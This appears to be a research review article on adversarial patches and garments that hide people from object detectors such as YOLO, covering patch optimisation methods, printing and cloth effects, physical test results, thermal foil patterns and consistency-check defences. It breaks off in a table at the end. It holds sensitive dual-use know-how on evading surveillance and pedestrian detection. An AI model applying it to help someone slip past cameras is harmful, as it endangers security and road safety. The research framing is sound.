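# Adversarial patches that hide objects from detectors such as YOLO, and how consistency checks catch them

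## What does it take to hide an object from a detector?

An adversarial patch is a pattern that causes a computer-vision model to make a mistake on any image that contains it. The pattern may be added digitally to an image file, or printed on cardboard or a T-shirt and carried past a camera. Many of these patches target object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around the things in a picture and label each one, for example as a person, car or dog. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars use such detectors, so an intruder could use a patch that makes a detector miss a person.

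*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented an adversarial patch, about 40 cm square, that targets YOLOv2, a 2017 detector from the well-known YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. The detector mostly missed people who held the patch in front of their bodies, although anyone watching the footage could see both the person and the cardboard. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) proposed catching such patches by also running the detector on parts of the image and raising an alarm if it finds a person in one part but misses that person in a larger part.

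Both the attack and the defence turn on how a detector decides that a box is worth reporting.

### How YOLO scores a box

YOLO is a one-stage detector, meaning a single network predicts boxes from pixels in one pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divided the image into a grid and trained the cell containing an object's centre to detect that object. Each cell predicts a few boxes, each with five numbers: two for position, two for width and height, and a confidence, which later work usually calls objectness. The cell also predicts a probability for each class, given that it contains an object. The first YOLO had a 7 by 7 grid with two boxes per cell, so it proposed 98 boxes per image.

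Strictly, Redmon and colleagues defined the confidence as the probability that the box contains an object, times the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For an attacker the detail matters little. What matters is the multiplication that follows:

score for "person" = objectness × probability of "person" given an object

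YOLOv2 kept this rule with a finer grid. Each cell is 32 pixels wide and has five boxes, each with its own objectness and class probabilities. A 416 × 416 pixel image therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, nearly all of them on background.

The software removes unwanted boxes in two steps. It first discards every box whose score falls below the detection threshold. Then it removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. There is no standard threshold. Thys and colleagues used 0.4, while the online YOLOv8 demo from Ultralytics, the company that develops many of the recent YOLO models, shows 0.25. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more of the real objects but also keeps more boxes that contain no object.

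Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and one box fits a pedestrian well. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the detector's own.

| Situation | Objectness | Person probability | Score | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | box kept |
| Patch cuts objectness | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | box discarded |
| Patch cuts person probability | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 | box discarded |
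| Patch cuts both a little | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | box discarded |

In the last row, neither cut would have been enough alone (0.60 × 0.95 is 0.57, and 0.90 × 0.60 is 0.54). Even so, Thys and colleagues hid more people by lowering objectness alone than by lowering both factors. Lowering the class probability also tended to change the predicted class instead of removing the box. One of their patches came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

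A patch must suppress more than one box to hide a person. Several boxes overlap any pedestrian, and duplicate removal normally deletes the weaker ones. If a patch lowers the best box's score from 0.855 to 0.19 but leaves a neighbour at 0.80, the detector keeps the neighbour and still reports the person. According to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a detector usually produces hundreds or thousands of candidates that overlap an object, and the attack has to beat all of them at once. That is much harder than changing the single output of an image classifier.

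A square of cardboard on someone's chest can affect a box that runs from head to foot because YOLO uses features from the entire image to predict every box. Redmon and colleagues designed it this way, and they credited the design with cutting mistakes on background to less than half the number made by an older detector, Fast R-CNN. Cropping the patch out of the image removes its influence, and the consistency check of Liang and colleagues relies on this.

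According to Ultralytics' reference page *Detection Head*, only YOLOv1 through YOLOv5 have a separate objectness score. Since YOLOv8, the score for "person" is the network's class score, so a patch that works by lowering objectness must lower the class score instead. The page also describes each class score as independent of the others, in which case lowering the score for "person" need not raise the one for "teddy bear". There are also more boxes to deal with, since an image 640 pixels square gives 8,400 candidates from three grids of different fineness.

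*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of output layers that learns to predict one box per object, returns at most 300 boxes per image and needs no duplicate removal. Users have to select this output, because the default uses duplicate removal, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO Architecture Explained*. Predicting one box per object might leave an attacker with fewer box scores to lower, but this is a guess, and tests with a patch optimised against this output could easily show the opposite.

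### Detectors that work differently

In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a first network scores thousands of locations for objectness and passes on a few hundred proposals. A second network then classifies each proposal as an object class or as background. An attacker can hide an object by keeping the first network from passing on its proposals, or by getting the second network to label them all as background. According to *DPatch* (2018), an earlier Google patch, built to make image classifiers output "toaster", had no effect on Faster R-CNN because the detector generates about 20,000 regions. The YOLOv2 patch of Thys and colleagues also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

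DETR, the first transformer detector, has a fixed set of slots, called queries. Each query outputs a box and a class, and the class can be "background". Training matches each real object with exactly one query, so there are no duplicates to remove. DETR also has no separate objectness score, so to hide an object, a patch has to push the relevant queries towards "background".

The attack in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) hid objects from a detector using a patch in the top-left part of the image, not on any particular object. The evaluation excluded detected boxes that lay mostly under the patch, so that it measured missed objects elsewhere in the scene. The attack works through attention, the operation by which a transformer mixes information between distant parts of an image.

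The evidence does not show that transformers are safer or less safe in general. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested hiding patches on eleven undefended detectors. The transformer, DDETR, did worst, with an average precision for persons of 4.56 on a scale of 0 to 100, against 21.73 for YOLOv2 and 65.14 for YOLOv7. Those patches were optimised on the detectors under test, but according to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), most existing attacks are designed for convolutional detectors, which include most YOLO models, and transfer poorly to transformers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), attacks transferred easily between versions of DETR but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN. Those attacks were digital changes to the image, not patches, so they are weaker evidence about physical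 patches.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

A hiding attack makes the detector output no box for an object that is there. An appearing attack produces a box where there is no such object. A third kind leaves the box in place and changes its label.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. The targeted version of *DPatch* makes the detector report the patch as an object and ignore everything else in the image, so it creates one detection and hides the rest. A burglar labelled "teddy bear" is effectively hidden from an alarm that reacts only to "person", while a wrong label may do little harm in a car that brakes for any obstacle.

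A claim that an attack works, or that a defence stops it, also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and knows. Patch attackers may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like, but nothing outside it. The attack in *Corrupting Attention* is instead limited to changes too small to notice. It requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, which someone walking past a camera does not normally have.

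The patch's position matters a good deal. Thys and colleagues optimised their patch at the centre of the person, and when it failed to hide someone, it was usually off-centre. The threat model also includes the patch's size, in centimetres or pixels (*DPatch* used patches as small as 40 by 40 pixels), and the number of patches. When Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 with one, two and three patches, its average precision was 32.20, 29.83 and 27.14. The first patch caused most of the drop. Defences with a mathematical guarantee have to assume limits on size and number, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who exceeds them.

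The attacker's knowledge can vary more than any of these factors. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel of the patch changes the score. An attacker without the weights can make a patch against another detector and hope it also works on the target. A defence-aware attacker, often called adaptive in the literature, also knows the defence and optimises the patch to get past it. White-box and defence-aware attacks are easy to confuse, but a white-box attacker may know nothing about the defence. Most of the evidence for patch defences comes from tests against attackers of that kind.

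### How researchers keep score

The most common measure is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A box usually counts as right if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and papers write AP at this threshold as AP@0.5. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AP averages precision across the recall levels.

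Attack success rate, a simpler measure, is the share of attacked objects that the detector misses at one fixed threshold. It can disagree with AP, which also takes low thresholds into account. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the detector discards a box with a score of 0.19, so the attack succeeds, but the box still adds to AP. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* reports both figures for this reason. A deployed camera runs at one threshold, so the success rate is closer to what an operator would experience.

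A sheet of cardboard hides part of a person whatever is printed on it, so an optimised patch needs to be compared with one that isn't optimised. Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise for this. At their threshold, the detector still found 87.14% of people behind the noise patch, but only 26.46% behind the best optimised one. It found 100% without any patch, but only because they took its own output on the clean images as the correct answer.

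Mean IoU (mIoU) measures how well a defence locates the patch by comparing the pixels the defence marks with the pixels the patch covers. Suppose the patch covers 1,600 pixels and the defence marks 2,000, of which 1,200 are correct. The defence has missed 400 pixels and wrongly marked 800, so the IoU is 1,200 / (1,200 + 400 + 800) = 0.5. Zheng and colleagues compute mIoU both per image and over all pixels pooled; pooling gives large patches more weight.

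The false alarm rate is the share of clean images on which a defence raises an alarm. Even at a rate of 1%, a system that checks one frame per second would raise 864 false alarms a day, and a guard would soon switch the system off.

Most of these measurements use photographs from INRIA Person or COCO. INRIA Person shows pedestrians, mostly full-length, while COCO is larger and shows everyday scenes with many classes of object. Thys and colleagues chose INRIA because COCO may label a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for the patch. INRIA results therefore come from fairly easy pictures of upright people, which are close to the best case for an attacker placing a patch in the middle of the body.

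### What a defence is for

A defence can aim to raise an alarm, to locate the patch, or to recover the hidden object so that the detector reports it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, left attackers with the lowest success rate.

Liang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first paints suspicious pixels grey and runs the detector again to try to recover the missed person. The second, the consistency check, mainly raises an alarm. An alarm may be enough for a guard at a monitor, who can look at the picture and see who is there, but a self-driving car has to locate the pedestrian quickly.

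## How is a hiding patch made?

Engineers train an object detector by running it on labelled images, measuring how wrong its boxes are, and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error. Thys and colleagues made their patch with nearly the same procedure. They froze the weights, adjusted only the patch's pixels, and chose a measure of error that fell as YOLOv2 missed more people.

Thys and colleagues started with a patch of random noise. They ran YOLOv2 on ordinary photographs to find the people, pasted the current patch onto each person, and ran the detector again. They then used backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each patch pixel would affect the detector's scores, and changed every pixel slightly in the direction that lowered those scores. They repeated this over many photographs until a single pattern worked on many different people. Liang and colleagues used the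 same method and needed about six hours on a GPU server for each patch. An attacker has to do this only once, because the finished patch works on new images without further computation.

YOLOv2 itself supplied the bounding boxes, so the photographs needed no human labels. Thys and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could therefore make a patch using footage from the target site. They presumed this patch would work better there than a general one, but didn't test it.

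A pattern fitted to one exact appearance would probably stop working after a slight tilt or a change of light. Thys and colleagues therefore rotated the pasted patch at random by up to 20 degrees, varied its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. Only a pattern that worked under most of these conditions could lower the average score. Researchers call this approach expectation over transformation. It prepares a patch only for the variations that its makers simulate. Thys and colleagues did not vary the patch's position on the body, which probably explains why it failed off-centre.

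### The loss

The optimiser reduces a single number, called the loss. Liang and colleagues write it as

L = L_obj + αL_tv + βL_nps

Thys and colleagues use the same three terms with α and β swapped.

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Once the patch has lowered that score enough for another box to score highest, the next round of changes to the patch targets that box, so training deals with the overlapping boxes in turn.

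L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is low for a picture with gradual colour changes and high for one that looks like television static. It matters because a camera some metres away would blur fine speckle into a uniform colour.

L_nps, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. It adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour that a common printer can produce. Without it, the optimiser could produce a patch with colours that can't be printed accurately.

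The weights α and β set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to hiding people. Both terms rule out some patterns that might hide people better, so an attacker who only edits image files could drop these terms.

Thys and colleagues also tried other choices for the first term, but none worked as well as objectness alone. YOLOv2 found 26.46% of people when the patch targeted objectness, 39.31% when it targeted the product of class score and objectness, and 77.58% when it targeted only the class score. The last figure was less than ten points below the result for random noise. This may be partly because YOLOv2's class probabilities add up to 1, so a patch can lower "person" only by raising another class, in a box filled mostly by a human body. Thys and colleagues also expected a patch that comes to resemble another class to work less well on detectors trained on other sets of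 objects, which may not include that class.

Later attacks add more terms to the loss. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that if an attack only lowers confidence, the rest of the detector can compensate. Their loss lowers the confidence of "person" boxes, pushes confident boxes away from the person's true position, and interferes with the removal of duplicate boxes. A fourth term keeps the patch's colours and brightness in a realistic range. They report that, on several detectors, their attack has a higher success rate than existing ones.

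The reasoning behind the duplicate-removal term is doubtful, however. The term is meant to make confident boxes delete one another, but its formula penalises overlap between them, and boxes that do not overlap all survive duplicate removal. The formula also multiplies in the boxes' confidences, so the term may help simply by lowering those. The YOLO26 output that returns one box per object has no duplicate removal for the term to act on.

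### Why a small pattern can affect a whole box

The receptive field of a unit in a neural network is the part of the image that can influence it. According to *PatchGuard* (2020), each of the final local features in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels. That is larger than the 224 by 224 images the network usually takes, so a patch anywhere in the picture can influence many features. Each feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. This fits the behaviour of YOLO patches, because a patch on the chest is close to the grid cell responsible for detecting the person.

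*PatchGuard* gives a second reason. A patch's pixels can take any value, so they can produce local features far larger than natural ones, and the network adds features together. In an invented example, 45 local features each add 1 to the score for "person" and the patch drives four others to −20 each. The total is 45 − 80 = −35, so the four features outweigh the other 45. *PatchGuard* analyzes classifiers, but detectors also compute their scores from weighted sums, so they probably share the weakness.

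A patch doesn't have to touch the object. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) attacked objects with patches placed elsewhere in the image. The paper suggests this works because detectors also use the surrounding scene (a road makes a car more likely), which usually helps them but also lets a patch outside the object affect detection. It proposes training detectors to rely less on context. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a patch placed anywhere in the image cut a YOLO detector's AP, averaged over all classes, from 65.70% to 0.02%, a drop that hiding part of the object cannot explain.

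A patch hides a person much less effectively when it is small relative to them. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) varied this scale and measured the AP of YOLOv4-tiny, a small version of YOLO. The AP was 1.64% at a scale of 0.3, 17.27% at 0.2 and 74.60% at 0.1, so halving the scale from 0.2 to 0.1 removed most of the patch's effect.

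These findings explain how a patch can reach a box's score, but not why one particular pattern lowers it. Liang and colleagues offered a conjecture in their 2021 preprint. They found that patch pixels often contributed more to the probability of "person" than the rest of the picture did, although they had expected the patch to reduce that probability. In the optimisation, they found that the change that lowers objectness also raises this contribution for 50.3% of patch pixels, but for only 7.93% of normal pixels.

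From this they suggested that the patch adds phantom people in front of the real one. A "person in person" contradicts what the detector learned in training, so it misses the real person.

The support for this conjecture is weak. Liang and colleagues called it only a possible explanation and did not test it. Their measurement could also have a simpler explanation, because YOLO's person probability is conditional on the box containing an object, so an attack on objectness does not need to lower it. Photographs of people standing in front of other people are also common, so a detector should be familiar with the arrangement. The strongest evidence against the conjecture is an experiment in the same preprint, in which Liang and colleagues adjusted a patch to remove its unusually high contribution to "person" and it still hid the person holding it. Phantom people are therefore probably unnecessary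 for the attack, though they might still play a part in some patches.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

The patch of Thys and colleagues is a garish blur that is easy for a guard to notice. Hu, Kung and colleagues required the patch to look like a natural picture, such as a dog. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers, the latent vector, into a realistic image. Their optimiser changed the latent vector instead of the pixels, so it could choose only among images that the GAN can produce. They also capped the size of the numbers in the vector, because extreme values give unrealistic pictures. Raising the cap makes the patch more effective but less natural-looking.

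The constraint made the patches look more natural. In surveys of 24 people each, 8.3% of participants judged a patch by Thys and colleagues natural, compared with 66.7% for one of the GAN patches. In the survey that included a real photograph of a dog, all participants judged the photograph natural, and 62.5% judged a generated patch natural.

To measure how much this weakened the attack, Hu, Kung and colleagues ran six detectors on the INRIA photographs. The figures below are average precision (AP) in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The grey patch shows the effect of just covering part of the person.

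| Detector | Plain grey patch | GAN patch made for this detector | Unconstrained 2019 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.66 | 12.06 | 2.13 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.17 | 34.93 | 22.51 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.52 | 10.02 | 8.74 |
| YOLOv4 | 66.52 | 22.63 | 12.89 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.74 | 8.67 | 3.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.54 | 42.47 | 39.41 |

The GAN patches did worse than the patch of Thys and colleagues on all six detectors, by 1 to 12 points. The comparison favours the GAN patches, since each was made for the detector it was tested on, while Thys and colleagues' single patch was used on all six. However, Hu, Kung and colleagues minimised the product of objectness and class score, which was the weaker choice in the 2019 tests, so some of the gap may come from that choice and not from the patches' natural look.

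Average precision (AP) figures for hiding patches are comparable only within one paper. For the 2019 patch against YOLOv2, Hu, Kung and colleagues report an AP of 2.13%, with the patch facing the camera and no random transformations. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists 25.5% for the same patch. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues measured 35.2% for it and 37.8% for a new patch they made with the published code.

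Hu, Kung and colleagues think that making a patch look more natural inevitably weakens it somewhat. An attack needs a distortion that happens to trigger a strong response from the detector, but training on large collections of photographs has already made the detector ignore most distortions that occur naturally. A more natural patch is closer to those ignored distortions.

The constraint also made it harder to prepare the patch for varied conditions. When rotation, blur, creases and other changes were applied together in testing, the AP of YOLOv4-tiny was 63.37% for a GAN patch optimised without them and 60.44% for one optimised with all of them, so the preparation barely helped. Hu, Kung and colleagues suspect that the GAN's range of images is too limited to include a patch that works under all these changes. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of GAN-based patches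 in *DAP*. The choice of GAN also matters. Patches that looked like anime faces left YOLOv4-tiny with an AP of 34% to 40%, compared with 8.67% for the dog patch.

A small search space helps attackers who cannot compute gradients. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) tries latent vectors of only 128 numbers, about a thousandth as many as a search over pixels would involve, and keeps those that work best.

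Newer work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Lin, Chu and colleagues did this in *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) because earlier methods needed a lot of tuning to produce patches that were both inconspicuous and effective. *DiffPatch* (2024) starts from a reference image that the attacker chooses and tries to preserve its content while optimising the patch. Yan, Zou and colleagues re-examined existing methods in *Diff-NAT* (2026) and concluded that naturalness constraints still limit the strength of attacks by shrinking the space of possible ones. To reduce this loss of strength, they propose optimising how the diffusion model represents an object class along with the patch.

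Natural-looking patches are weaker, but they may be harder to defend against. Most of the defences Zheng and colleagues tested raised person AP only slightly against such patches. Their explanation is that many defences have learned what typical patches look like, and natural-looking ones don't fit that pattern.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment

A single patch on a T-shirt works only while the camera has a good view of it. When the wearer turns, the camera captures a distorted piece of the patch, which Hu, Huang and colleagues call the segment-missing problem. To solve this, they required any piece of the cloth to work as an attack by itself.

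Repeating an existing patch across the fabric doesn't meet this requirement. Hu, Huang and colleagues cut random squares from cloth tiled with the 2019 patch and pasted them onto people in the INRIA images. A random square usually contains parts of several patches but no complete one. YOLOv2's AP was 82.7% with these squares, compared with 35.2% with the intact patch. They then trained a network that generates fabric patterns of any size, and searched for the best repeating unit while treating its edges as joined, so that the search also covered squares cut across a seam. Random squares from the resulting pattern lowered AP to 36.2%, one point above the result for the intact patch.

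The texture also worked better when more cloth was visible. In videos of people wearing the garments, its success rate, averaged over nine detection thresholds, was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt.

The texture's bright repeating shapes are very conspicuous. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) instead limits the design to a camouflage pattern with a few flat colours. The optimiser works on a simulated 3D person in a T-shirt and trousers, moving points that determine where each area of colour lies. In a survey of 93 people, the camouflage scored an average of 4.89 out of 7 for naturalness. Two ordinary patterns scored 6.08 and 5.05, and five other adversarial designs scored significantly lower than the camouflage.

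When Hu, Chu and colleagues gave the optimiser more freedom to recolour individual pixels, the attack succeeded more often but the pattern looked less like camouflage. In simulation, the constrained version still hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 99.36% of cases, from YOLOv3 in 94.53% and from the transformer detector DDETR in 88.77%.

Their paper also shows how much a success rate depends on the rule for counting a person as found. Under the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, a person counts as hidden if the detector's box is far too large, although a guard would still get an alarm. The 2022 texture hid people from Faster R-CNN in 99.98% of cases under this rule. When Hu, Chu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, the texture's success rate fell to 21.73%, while the camouflage kept 99.21%. At that threshold, the tiled 2019 patch reached 72.27% and the tiled GAN patch 43.66%. The natural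 look lowered the GAN patch's success rate by almost 29 points relative to the 2019 patch, yet the camouflage beat both, probably because its makers optimised it as a complete outfit instead of tiling a finished patch.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) evaluates existing defences against clothing covered in adversarial texture because they had mostly been tested on smaller patches.

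*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from small tiles and optimises both the pattern on each tile and the arrangement of the tiles. Extra terms in the loss make neighbouring tiles join smoothly and prevent the optimiser from using only a few of them. In tests on simulated people with YOLOv5, single patches from five earlier methods succeeded in 12.6% to 72.5% of cases. The weakest, the 2019 patch, did no better than random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the same five patterns over the whole outfit raised success to between 62.1% and 97.2%. The 2023 camouflage reached 73.6% and the *AdvTiles* camouflage 97.5%.

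Tiling helped here but hurt in the 2022 test because the two tests covered different amounts of each person's clothing. The 2022 test pasted one patch-sized square of cloth onto each person, whereas Wang and colleagues covered the entire outfit, so tiling greatly increased the adversarial area.

The new camouflage did about as well as the strongest conspicuous pattern, so in this test looking natural made it almost no weaker. That conclusion is less certain because the table measures only detection, not how natural each pattern looks. Wang and colleagues also used the same simulated person for optimisation and testing, which favours a pattern designed on that person.

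A hiding patch can work on detectors that have no separate objectness score. Wang and colleagues lower the "person" confidence of the box that best fits the wearer, and they report an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors, including recent YOLO models of this kind.

The pattern works less well at a distance. In simulation, its success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector misses more people at longer range whatever they wear. The pattern's advantage over random camouflage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29, a larger drop than in its success rate alone.

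## Do printed patches work in front of a real camera?

Printed patches can hide people from a detector, but less often than the same patterns pasted into image files, and mostly at distances of a few metres. Thys and colleagues filmed their cardboard patch in use, but they measured its effectiveness on photographs with the patch pasted in. Later researchers have measured how much less effective a patch becomes when it is printed and filmed.

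### What changes between the file and the camera

The non-printability term in the patch loss discourages colours that print badly, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found it hard to choose a good weight for that term. Instead, they compared 960 colour cells in a digital palette with the same cells printed on a T-shirt, and fitted a formula that predicts the printed colour from the digital one. Every patch pixel passes through this formula during optimisation, so the optimiser works with the colours the camera will record. Another option is to show the pattern on a screen instead of printing it. In a test described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a person held up a laptop displaying the pattern.

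Prints are also darker and less detailed than the files. In a 2021 preprint, Liang and colleagues measured printed patches as 30 levels darker on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. Printing and photography also removed the finest texture. One patch, which they had adjusted to get past their own first defence, hid a person in the image file but failed in print. They then simulated printing during the optimisation by blurring the patch slightly and subtracting 30 from every pixel's red, green and blue values, and the resulting patch worked in print. They gave a few example pictures but no success rate for printed patches, so the experiment shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

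Cloth adds folds that change as the wearer moves. Rotating and resizing a flat pattern does not reproduce them, so Xu and colleagues recorded how real cloth deforms. They filmed a person walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard and matched the corners of the squares between frames. From the matched corners they calculated a thin plate spline, a smooth warp that moves each corner to its new position and bends everything in between. They applied these warps to the pattern during optimisation so that it would also work on creased cloth.

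A patch covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. Suppose a person 170 cm tall fills 340 pixels of the image's height, or 2 pixels per centimetre. A patch 24 cm wide then covers 48 pixels. At four times the distance it covers 12, and any detail narrower than 2 cm is smaller than a pixel. The random resizing during optimisation allows for this, but its range depends on the attacker's photographs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that patches made with images about 600 pixels wide do poorly on images from driving datasets, which are at least 1,200 pixels wide and show pedestrians as a smaller share of the picture. They made people a smaller share of the training images too, by adding a border around about half of them to bring them up to 1,920 pixels square. Enlarging the photographs instead would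 have enlarged the people as well.

Viewing angle is a problem when wearers turn away, and also when a camera mounted on a wall or pole looks down at them. The tests in *AdvSerial* (2026) reproduced this steep view with cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors.

The last change to the picture happens inside the camera, where an image signal processor turns the sensor's raw data into an ordinary colour image. Different processors do this differently. In the experiments in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), the same manipulated raw image produced a different colour pattern on each processor, and fewer than 8% of the images made to attack one processor also worked on the others. Those attacks used faint changes across the whole image, which processing can easily erase. The bold shapes of a patch probably survive better, but an attacker who tests with one phone still cannot be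 sure the patch will work with another camera.

### The adversarial T-shirt

Xu and colleagues ran one of the first quantitative tests of an adversarial garment on moving people. They optimised their pattern on 40 short videos from four scenes, 2,003 frames in all, and printed it on a white T-shirt. They then filmed another 24 videos with an iPhone X, some in new places with new people. Each showed two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. They measured the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

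To isolate the effect of the folds, they also made a pattern without the cloth warps and remade the 2019 patch with its published code, at the same size and on the same training videos. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Digital" means they used software to insert the pattern into videos of a moving person.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
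|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| New pattern without cloth warps | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| New pattern with cloth warps | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |

In five of the six comparisons, the printed pattern's success rate on film was 75% to 77% of its digital rate. Moving cloth reduced success much more. The 2019 patch hid nearly three-quarters of people when Thys and colleagues pasted it onto still photographs, but its success rate was only 24% in the digital test on the moving shirt. A digital test can therefore predict the physical result fairly well if it simulates the right conditions, such as moving cloth.

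The shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 averaged 57% but varied widely. It succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% in the new places. With the wearer 1 to 2 metres from the camera, it succeeded in 63% of frames when they ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat, because sitting hides more of the pattern. It worked well up to about 4 metres away, but beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. It also worked well up to 20 degrees from face-on, but its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees. Busy backgrounds mattered less, and the shirt succeeded in 73% of frames in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

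Xu and colleagues tested the shirt with a detection threshold of 0.7, so a wearer whom the detector found with a score of 0.6 counted as hidden. The same wearer would have counted as detected at the 0.4 threshold that Thys and colleagues used, so the shirt's success rates at ordinary settings would be the same or lower. Liang and colleagues later ran their consistency check on 20 images of the shirt and flagged them all.

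### Tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent patches do better on digital benchmarks, but physical tests have not expanded to match. Yan and colleagues, whose 2026 patch also targets duplicate removal, printed it at 24 by 24 cm and had volunteers wear it 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from a camera, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. They report high success rates, with the best results at 1 to 1.5 metres and from the front, but don't name the detector used in these trials. Their description of 1.5 metres as typical of long-range surveillance is hard to accept, because few security cameras are that close to anyone and the T-shirt already worked at 4 metres in 2019.

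Cao and colleagues printed a patch on A4 paper, attached it to the chest of a person standing still and facing a car, and drove the car towards them at about 7 km/h from 20 metres away, filming with an iPhone 15 Pro. When the person held a blank sheet instead, YOLOv4-tiny detected them with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed them continuously over roughly the last 4 metres. The longest unbroken gap in detection lasted 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds. With three older patches, including the 2019 one, the longest gap was between 5 and 12 frames under the same set-up.

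For a driver, the result is less alarming than it sounds. At 7 km/h, a car takes about ten seconds to cover the 20 metres to the person. If the longest gap between detections was 2.3 seconds, the detector must have found the person several times on the way, and a car that reacted to any of those detections could have stopped. At 50 km/h, the car would cover the last 4 metres in about 0.3 seconds, which is too little time to brake, so safety would depend on detections from further away. Cao and colleagues chose to concentrate on close range, arguing that missing a person further off is unlikely to be a serious danger. That holds for a slow car but much less for a fast one.

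Cao and colleagues use a better measure, however. They count a person as hidden only if no box touches that person. A patch sometimes breaks the detector's box into several small ones, or leaves one box around the head and shoulders. Under the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, either result counts as a miss, although a car would still brake. *AdvSerial* keeps the usual threshold.

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the camera, the place and usually the wearer's position. Many of the tests also count frames, and frames from one video are nearly identical. A hundred frames of one person walking past one camera are much weaker evidence about other people and cameras than a hundred separate encounters would be. None of the tests used an installed surveillance system with its own compression, lighting and viewing angle, so the success rates are probably closer to an upper limit than to what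 an intruder could expect.

### Infrared patches

Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so printed colours don't work against them. An attacker can instead change a surface's emissivity, which is how readily it radiates heat. Aluminium foil has low emissivity, so it looks cold to a thermal camera even when it is as warm as the skin beneath it. Foil and insulating tape can therefore form a pattern of dark and light squares on a person's chest.

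In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) optimised such a pattern on a grid of 8 by 6 squares. Each square has to be either foil or tape, but gradient methods need values that change smoothly, so the team used Gumbel-Softmax, which treats each square as a probability during optimisation and pushes it towards 0 or 1. Software located the shoulders and hips of people in the training images and warped the pattern to fit, so it would also work from an angle.

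The physical test used 24 videos of 100 frames each, showing people at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres, facing the camera and turned 45 degrees to either side. The detection threshold was 0.3, which makes hiding much harder than the 0.7 used for the T-shirt, and the detector found 98.7% of people without a patch. The foil pattern hid people in 94.45% of cases on average, with 98.2% at 2 metres and 90.1% at 8 metres. These are the best physical results of any patch described here, and the pattern worked over a wider range of angles than the T-shirt did.

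The results were worse outdoors and depended heavily on the background. Chen and colleagues made two more patterns, one for vegetation and one for buildings, and built a device of 24 panels whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so a wearer could switch patterns. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Pattern | Indoors | Field | City |
|---|---|---|---|
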